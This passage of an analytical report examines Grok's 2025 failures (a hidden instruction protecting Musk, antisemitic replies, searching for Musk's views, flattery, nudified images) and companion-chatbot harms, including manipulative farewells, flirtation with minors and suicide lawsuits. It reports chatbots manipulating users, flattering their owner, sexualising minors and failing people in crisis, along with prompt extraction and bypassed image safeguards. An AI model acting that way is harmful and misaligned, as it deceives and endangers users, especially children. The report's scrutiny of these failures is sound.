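Meta trained each new version of its characters before releasing it, whereas xAI changed Grok's behaviour several times in 2025 by editing a few lines of its instructions, and users noticed within hours. People can talk to Grok privately, in an app or a tab on X, or tag @grok in a public post to get a short public reply. Most of Grok's notorious answers were public replies, and the private chatbot did not always have the same problem.

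### An instruction to ignore Musk's critics

In February 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 3, users asked the chatbot who spread the most misinformation and got it to show its reasoning. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" added it without asking anyone. He also said that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved. Days earlier, Babuschkin had stepped in after Grok told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, so an employee might well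 have thought that another protective edit would be welcome.

The cause is clearer here than in any later Grok episode. Users could read the instruction, the company admitted to it, and Grok's behaviour matched its wording. When Fortune asked the question after the reversal, Grok answered that Musk does amplify disinformation, though he is "not the top dog". The only evidence about who wrote the instruction, and why, is Babuschkin's word. Even on his account, one employee could change what a public chatbot said about the company's owner without review.

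Some users thought the instruction was politically dangerous as well as a mistake. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports one user's argument that the instruction might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech because Musk was then working for the US government.

### "White genocide" in answers about baseball

In mid-May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a claim about a pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok's answer did not mention baseball. Musk had been promoting the unfounded claim that white South African farmers were victims of a genocide.

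xAI blamed the unauthorised 3:15 a.m. edit to Grok's prompt. It did not name the person responsible or publish the text. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* notes that the hour made many people suspect Musk himself, but nobody has produced evidence that he did it.

The replies support xAI's explanation. Retraining a model on political material might change its answers about South Africa, but would be unlikely to make it raise the subject when asked about baseball. An instruction that accompanies every question could easily do that. The instruction also seems to have had more control over which subject Grok raised than over what it concluded. In the baseball reply, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts and officials had described it as imagined. It must have got that information from its training or from retrieved text.

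The edit was easy to notice because Grok brought up white genocide in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* argues that the irrelevant replies almost guaranteed the attempt would backfire, but predicts that later interventions will be subtler and more relevant. If Grok had raised the subject only when people asked about South African farms, users would have found it much harder to tell whether a new instruction had changed its answers.

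The same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". The Grok account later blamed a programming error. A chatbot can't inspect the software around it, so its explanation of a fault is weak evidence unless the company confirms it.

xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Until then, outsiders had depended on getting the chatbot to reveal its instructions.

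### The July update

Musk still thought Grok relied too much on the established press. In June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths.

On Sunday 6 July, xAI edited Grok's public prompt. The new text included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. When the edit took effect is slightly uncertain, because Lucas Hansen of CivAI dates it to Monday in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025).

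| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 6 July | xAI adds the two instructions to the public prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A software update brings old instructions back into use |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the antisemitic replies and starts investigating |
| 8 July, about 3 p.m. | The update's 16 hours end, and Grok calls its earlier posts an error |
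| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI launches Grok 4 |
| 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises and blames the software update |

The worst replies came on 8 July. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok responded with remarks about Jewish surnames and used the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". Asked why, it described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and sending them to camps. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler", from a villain in a 1992 video game.

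xAI stopped Grok's text replies that evening, and for a while the account could answer only with pictures. The company also deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt, and many people took this as an admission that the line was responsible.

Three days later, xAI blamed different text. Engadget reproduces the three instructions it identified. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The third was to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging answer ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hateful views already in a thread.

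The instruction to reflect the tone of earlier posts plausibly explains what happened in the Steinberg thread. When someone tags @grok, the software gives the model earlier posts as well as the new question. If those posts are full of rage and antisemitic jokes, an instruction to reflect their tone makes another antisemitic joke more likely. Grok's public reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next person who tags it gives it an even more hateful thread to match. Bing Chat had a similar problem in 2023, when search results about Sydney's outbursts encouraged more of them.

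The timing also fits. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific is 3 p.m. the next day, or 6 p.m. on the US east coast, and Czopek reports that Grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error" around then.

However, the late-night update can't explain everything that went wrong that week. Over the weekend, Grok had already told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. It had also named Jewish executives when a user asked which group put subversive themes into Hollywood films. The changes made in the preceding days may have caused these replies, but xAI's explanation did not cover them.

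The three lines that xAI blamed came from old code, through what the company called an "upstream code path", and the public had been discussing different lines. Anyone who read the published prompt on 7 July would have seen the instruction to be suspicious of the media but not the one to mirror each thread. xAI later said that it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published a new prompt.

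### How much came from the model?

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This could mean that nobody had changed the weights, or that the weights did not matter. The evidence for the first meaning is fairly good, and there is almost none for the second.

The company found the three lines through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose Grok joins in with the jokes in a hateful thread 30 times out of 100 with every instruction in place, but only 2 times out of 100 without the line about tone. The line clearly matters, but because both tests use the same weights, engineers couldn't tell from them how a different model would have responded to it. xAI did not publish its results or the threads it used.

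Users reported that the private Grok tab behaved normally while the public account was praising Hitler. If both ran on the same weights, the difference must have come from the instructions and posts that only the public account received, which supports xAI's explanation. But outsiders couldn't check whether the weights were the same, and few people would have given the private tab a long thread of antisemitic jokes.

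Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget he doubted that a line in a prompt was enough to cause the failure and thought a change in training was more likely. He said he would expect a company to discourage hate speech in post-training, or at least run a classifier to catch it, because one prompt line would be too weak a safeguard.

Messing had no inside information, and he was talking about the deleted "politically incorrect" line before xAI had named the other three. His doubt is less persuasive when applied to a set of instructions that included mirroring the tone of a thread. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, took nearly the opposite view, telling Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how a chatbot responds. But Messing's point about safeguards holds whichever lines were to blame. A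 filter on outgoing posts could have blocked praise of Hitler even if nobody knew what had caused it. After the posts appeared, xAI announced that it would screen for hate speech before Grok posted.

Musk put some of the blame on the model. A few days after the posts, he wrote on X that he had spent several hours trying to use the system prompt to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler", but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He promised to choose the training data for the next version more selectively. He was describing how hard Grok was to steer, not reporting an investigation of what happened on 8 July. Still, his remark makes it hard to read xAI's statement as ruling out the weights as a cause.

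The explanations had been changing all week. The Grok account first blamed "an earlier model iteration". xAI initially mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved", and Musk then said that Grok had been too eager to please. Leading questions contributed, but Grok named Hitler in reply to a user who had asked about a historical figure without mentioning him. Matching a user's tone doesn't by itself explain why Grok then gave a detailed answer about camps.

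Posts that Grok retrieved may also have contributed to the bad replies. Grok could read the thread and search X and the web, and one user noticed that a larger prompt edit two days before the worst replies had removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. Combined with an instruction to assume that the media are biased, this could have led Grok to trust an anonymous post more than a newspaper. Testing this would require the complete text that the model received for each reply, which xAI has not released. Screenshots aren't enough, because posts on X can contain instructions in characters that people can't see.

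The reintroduced instructions therefore probably triggered the outburst on 8 July, and the model probably already contained antisemitic material for them to draw out. It remains unknown how xAI had trained Grok in the preceding weeks, whether that training included any of the statements Musk collected in June, and how many antisemitic replies there were. Some people suspected emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one area makes it behave worse in others, but nobody outside xAI could check.

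### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the Hitler posts. Soon, when users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for what Musk had written about it. No published instruction explained this behavior. Willison asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning showed a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and then it answered "Israel".

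Willison examined the system prompt, which Grok 4 would readily repeat, and found nothing in it about consulting Musk. When he asked which side "one" should support instead of which side Grok supported, the model consulted a range of sources and compared the arguments. His best guess was that the model had inferred from its name that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's views when asked for its own.

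xAI's explanation was similar. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. In February an employee had instructed Grok to protect Musk from criticism. In July the model deferred to him without any published instruction to do so. It had apparently learned enough about its maker to connect the two, and the search tool did the rest.

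Much the same process led Grok 4 to search for its own surname, and the search turned up the "MechaHitler" meme. One Grok version's failure thus became input for the next, even though xAI had already removed the instructions that caused the original posts.

xAI dealt with both problems by editing the prompt. The new text told Grok to form its own view instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. So the remedy was in the configuration even though the cause seems to have been partly in the model, and it is a mistake to infer where a failure began from how the company fixed it.

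In November 2025, a few days after xAI released Grok 4.1, Grok's public account began praising Musk extravagantly. It rated him fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James, ranked his mind among the greatest in history and predicted that he could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things about me", and many of the replies disappeared.

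Many of the questions were jokes designed to get a ridiculous answer, but asking whether Musk or James is fitter is not a sophisticated attack, and a sound model would handle it easily. The Verge reported that the private chatbot gave the opposite answer about James, and that the public prompt contained no order to praise Musk. As in July, this suggests that something specific to the public account influenced the answers, perhaps an unpublished instruction or the surrounding posts. A general tendency to flatter, or Grok 4's habit of siding with Musk, seen in July, could also have contributed. xAI never published an investigation like the one in July, so the cause of this episode is the least certain of all.

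### A button for editing other people's photos

In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit any picture posted on the site by asking Grok. Users began asking it to undress people, mostly women, and to put them in transparent bikinis or sexual poses. Some of those pictured were children. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly beneath the original photo.

An image model that can change the clothes in a photo can also remove them, so this ability was predictable. xAI and X decided to offer it to a vast number of people, for any photo on the site, without asking whether the person in it had agreed. In the earlier episodes, xAI could at least say that an instruction had had unexpected effects. This time Grok was doing what users had asked, and the failure was that xAI allowed those requests.

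The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the fullest estimate of the scale. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) takes its figure from this work and gives it as a minimum, but it is a central estimate. The sample contained about a hundred sexualised images of children, so chance alone could make the true number of these images around a fifth higher or lower.

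Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* separately reports nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying image requests an hour in early January. Three million images in 11 days would be about 11,400 an hour. A gap of this size is unsurprising because the two counts used different definitions and covered different periods. At a steady rate, either figure means more than 1.5 million images in 11 days.

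Grok's written rules banned sexual images of children and gave that ban priority over every other instruction. But Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* found that the same rules, which xAI had published on GitHub, also told Grok to "assume good intent" and that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily mean underage. This guidance makes sense for avoiding needless refusals, since an 18-year-old is also a teenager. It is a poor rule for editing photos of strangers, because a mistaken approval can create an image of child abuse, which is far worse than wrongly denying a user a picture.

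xAI also had few people to deal with the problem. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, describes how the company measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. It also presents Grok's public use as an example of evaluating a model in the real world and reducing risks in real time. That same week, the public was finding out what the image feature would do.

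### What xAI restricted

On 9 January X limited image generation through the @grok account to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such pictures, but subscribers still could. Within a week the company announced that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* reports that the restrictions did not satisfy European authorities.

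The restrictions also left gaps. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and guides to getting round the limits were circulating publicly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The same article reports that SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February, put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

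The company has increasingly blamed users. In July 2026 xAI sued a man it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). In November SpaceX said people who generated prohibited images had deliberately broken its terms and worked aggressively to get around its protections, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026).

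In the original episode, users needed only a photo and a few words. If thousands of people an hour can get a prohibited result with a plain request, they aren't defeating a safeguard in any meaningful sense, though some people who used Grok after the January restrictions may have been. xAI was responsible for a feature that produced these results so readily, even though users are also responsible for what they requested.

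### The open cases

Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and some governments temporarily blocked Grok. Almost a year later, the main European cases are still undecided.

The British regulator Ofcom (2026) began investigating X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that in October it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It temporarily set aside the child-protection duties after X fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It is still gathering evidence and has not issued provisional findings. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

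The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a case on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the site. The case was still pending on 3 December. EU law requires very large platforms to report on their own risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far had mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, so X should have included it. X could reply that the law doesn't clearly define a related system, which is one of the points she wants the Commission to settle.

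Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry in February into whether X had broken privacy law by processing Europeans' personal data to make such images. In France, prosecutors extended a broader criminal investigation of X to Grok's deepfakes before investigating judges took it over in May. Musk had failed to appear for questioning in April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor wants the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that comes before any trial.

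The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes on 23 November 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok. Both rely on consumer protection laws, according to *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026). The states accuse the company of deliberately choosing weak safeguards, so the courts may have to examine who approved the image feature and what limits they considered. If the cases reach the stage where each side must hand over documents, those documents could reveal more about xAI's decisions than the company has published about any of the Grok episodes.

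## Which harms from companion chatbots trace to company policy and design?

In August 2025, Reuters reported that internal Meta rules had allowed chatbots to flirt with children. Few harmful chatbot behaviours are so clearly connected to a written decision. Outsiders rarely see a company's rules for what its chatbot may say, so in most other cases they have to infer the company's role from how an app behaves or from lawsuits that never reached a verdict.

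### What Meta's rules allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and covered Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. It defined the behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training these products. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

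Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit content that sexualises children. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to share the revised document.

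The error is hard to explain because, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. In a letter to Meta, US senator Ed Markey called the lapse "inexplicable" and noted that the company supposedly bars children from its platforms. One example in the rules concerned an eight-year-old. A bad passage could get past several reviewers if each read only part of a long document, but in his statement Stone didn't explain who wrote it or whether anyone objected.

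A model can follow rules like these and still do harm. Suppose a 13-year-old flirts with a chatbot, and a contractor compares two possible replies, one that flirts back and one that changes the subject. Both could be acceptable under Meta's old rules. If the contractor then has to pick the more engaging reply, they may well choose the flirtatious one, and training on that choice will make such replies more likely. The resulting model would pass a safety test written from the same rules. Nie and colleagues report that Meta's annotators did rank its characters' replies by how engaging they were, but it is unclear whether those annotators worked from these rules.

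The rules don't show how often the chatbots flirted with children, but The Wall Street Journal had already reported that they flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. So there is good evidence that Meta permitted the behaviour and that it happened. There is much less evidence about whether the rules caused it, since a model can learn to flirt even if no rule permits it, or about how the conversations affected the teenagers.

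### Chatbots that object when the user leaves

Many companion apps earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They ran 200 of these conversations in each of six apps, and two of the researchers classified the final replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

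PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59 per cent of users' goodbyes, Talkie to 57, Replika to 31, Character.ai to 26.5 and Chai to 13.5. The average for these five apps was 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. The paper's abstract applies the 37 per cent figure to all 1,200 goodbyes, but that figure leaves out Flourish. With Flourish included, the share is 31 per cent.

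These percentages are shares of goodbyes, and many users leave without saying one. In Flourish's records, only 11.5 per cent of conversations contained a farewell. If users of the other five apps said goodbye equally often, about 4 per cent of their conversations would include a manipulative reply. But people were more likely to say goodbye in long conversations, sometimes doing so in more than half of them. The most engaged users would therefore see these replies most often.

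De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies worked by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot named Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
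| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the ordinary farewell did. The increase of "up to 14×" given in the abstract is so large partly because people who got the ordinary farewell hardly ever wrote again. The most effective reply delayed people by 82 seconds.

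In a statistical analysis, De Freitas and colleagues linked the "one more thing" reply to curiosity and all five manipulative replies to anger, which led people to write more messages. Participants didn't seem to stay because they were having fun. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had written again after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent answered politely. One reassured the chatbot after it said it feared being left alone.

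The experiment is good evidence that such replies delay people, but a delay of a minute or so does little harm. Participants had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading. A final experiment found that the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so the tactics may not benefit the company either.

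It is less clear that the companies designed the replies. De Freitas and colleagues regard them as default behaviour because they appeared after only four exchanges, and suggest that Flourish didn't produce them because it focuses on wellness. But the six apps also differed in their models, instructions and characters. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters, and one written as a jealous girlfriend will probably respond jealously when the user says goodbye. A model could also have learned such replies from fiction, where people often protest when a lover leaves.

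Chai complicates the commercial explanation. In 2023 it published its method for choosing replies that kept users talking, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps. The company may have changed its system by 2025, and the system may have learned to avoid clingy goodbyes from the average user's reaction to them. To separate these causes, researchers would need to keep an app's model fixed while changing its characters, its prompt and the reward used to choose its replies.

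The companies could have stopped many of these replies, whatever their origin. De Freitas and colleagues detected farewells with a list of only 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". An app could use a similar list to recognise a goodbye and check its reply before sending it.

### When Replika removed a feature

In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion chatbot, which some users had treated as a romantic partner. Users reported reactions resembling grief, according to earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite.

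This case differs from the others because the company hurt people by removing a kind of conversation they were used to. Testing the new version for offensive or dangerous replies would not have revealed the problem, because what distressed users was the change from the old version. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it withdrew GPT-4o, though its users lost access to a whole model.

The reports don't show how many Replika users grieved or for how long, and users who felt relieved or indifferent had less reason to write about it. The reports also don't show that Replika should have kept the feature, which may itself have been harmful. But a company that encourages romantic attachment makes its later safety decisions more painful, so before launching a feature, it should consider how to withdraw it.

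### The Character.AI case

After her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's operator, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway's *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts Garcia's allegations, which the court had not tested. When defendants ask a judge to dismiss a case this early, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the law could offer a remedy.

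Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and talked mainly to characters based on the fantasy series Game of Thrones. According to Garcia, he became addicted within months, withdrew from others and quit his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media for his problems. App stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and over until August 2024, several months after his death.

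The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, that the app was a service rather than a product, and that they owed Sewell no legal duty. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app.

On 21 May 2025 Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages, giving users no way to exclude indecent content, and making characters imitate human habits such as saying "Uhm". Conway reasoned that only these alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker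 to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

Conway's distinction between design and ideas differs from the distinction between configuration and model. An age check is part of the configuration, but a habit of saying "Uhm" could come from the prompt or from human dialogue the model learned from. Garcia also alleges that characters written by users still depend mostly on the company's programming and training data. The source of the habit may not matter for the product claim, since the company chose both the model and the prompt. It matters to engineers because they can add an age check without retraining the model but may not be able to remove a learned habit as easily.

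The case also shows how hard it is to recognise a crisis in fictional role-play. Garcia alleges that characters had mentioned suicide in earlier chats. Sewell's final messages, as quoted in the order, did not mention it openly, so a filter that checked each message separately for explicit mentions would probably have missed them. A system that considered the earlier chats might have detected more, but it would also have had to distinguish a child in danger from one acting out a tragic story.

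Other authorities have since brought similar claims. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies as the first by a US state over an AI chatbot. The suit also concerns the app's human-like design.

### Adam Raine and the rules on self-harm

ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some people use it as a confidant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to release the model before a Google launch.

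They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm. In its guidelines, OpenAI first told the model to refuse such conversations, but later told it to stay in them and be supportive. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says that he got around its safeguards, in breach of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

It is fairly easy to show that a company changed its written rules, but the new rule isn't necessarily worse. A chatbot that refuses to talk to someone in despair may leave that person alone at a bad moment, while one that continues for hours has many more opportunities to say something dangerous. The effect of the change also depends on how well the company trained the model to follow the new rule, and on whether anything interrupted the conversation when the danger increased.

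To prove that testing was too short, the family would need OpenAI's internal records and reason to think that longer testing would have found the problem. Longer testing helps only if the tests cover the right problem, and OpenAI's release tests still included none for sycophancy when it released its flattering update to the same model a year later.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew, though this doesn't establish what happened in Adam's case. Even if safeguards never weakened, people who read more replies would be more likely to see an unsafe one. If each reply had a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe, someone who read a thousand replies would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply. A company that tests only short exchanges can therefore report a very low failure rate even though its heaviest users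 are quite likely to encounter a failure.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The state cites Adam Raine's death as an example of the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

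According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They object to the age ratings of 12 and 13 that OpenAI claimed for its app, and accuse the company of rushing out releases with too little testing. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Arizona also says ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends.

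Several of these claims concern design. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it imitate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI has admitted that its April 2025 update was too flattering, but described this as an unintended result of combining several changes. To prove that it was deliberate, the states would need evidence that the company knew ChatGPT was overly agreeable and kept it that way to increase engagement. The New York Times reported that OpenAI chose the April update despite its testers' unease, which gives the allegation some support but concerns only one release.

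OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that in June, when several states were already investigating, OpenAI had also said that ChatGPT estimates users' ages and directs people in difficulty to "trusted human contacts". These measures may well help, but they don't address claims about earlier versions that lacked them.

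The company also told reporters that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. Both figures could be true even if a few teenagers were seriously harmed. If 99 teenagers used the chatbot for ten minutes a day and one used it for six hours, the average would be 13.5 minutes. The number of teenagers who spend several hours a day on ChatGPT would be far more informative.

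The states are relying largely on consumer protection law, so they may be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled people about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A win on those grounds would be weaker evidence of the chatbot's effects than headlines might suggest.

### What randomised trials have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, is the best-known trial of chatbot use and loneliness. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. Their conversations were either open-ended or on assigned subjects, which were personal or impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the nine combinations and measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and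 problematic use.

In the study's most quoted result, people who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier and socialised less. This comparison wasn't randomised, because participants chose how long to chat. Someone going through a divorce, for example, may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect on their loneliness.

The random assignment gives better evidence about the effects of conversation type. Participants assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, so one design choice may improve one outcome and worsen another. The voice versions at first seemed more helpful than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

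Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been less lonely without one. It also covered only adults using a general-purpose assistant for one month, so its results may not apply to a teenager who has spent a year with a romantic character on another app.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games, and found no significant overall effect on their social lives. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, and those with a stronger desire for connection tended to see it that way. But the researchers couldn't assign people to see Replika as human, so this pattern, like the link between heavy use and loneliness, may not be causal.

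A small trial that finds no significant effect may have missed a modest one, and ten minutes a day is far less than the use described in the lawsuits. The result is a reason to doubt that brief daily use damages most people's relationships, but it is weak evidence that talking to a companion for hours is harmless.

An earlier study involving De Freitas, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that people who talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day over a week felt less lonely after each session. On most days, they also felt less lonely than the comparison group. Loneliness fell in the comparison group too over the week, probably because the study measured it repeatedly. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it may have left out some who disliked the experience.

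These results are compatible. A chatbot can make someone feel better for the evening, have no measurable effect on the average user after three weeks, and still become a problem for a few people who come to depend on it. None of the three trials was large enough to detect rare harms. If a harm affected one user in 10,000, a trial with 981 participants would have about a 9 per cent chance of including any cases. Among ten million users, the same rate would harm a thousand people.

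### What lawsuits and case reports cannot establish

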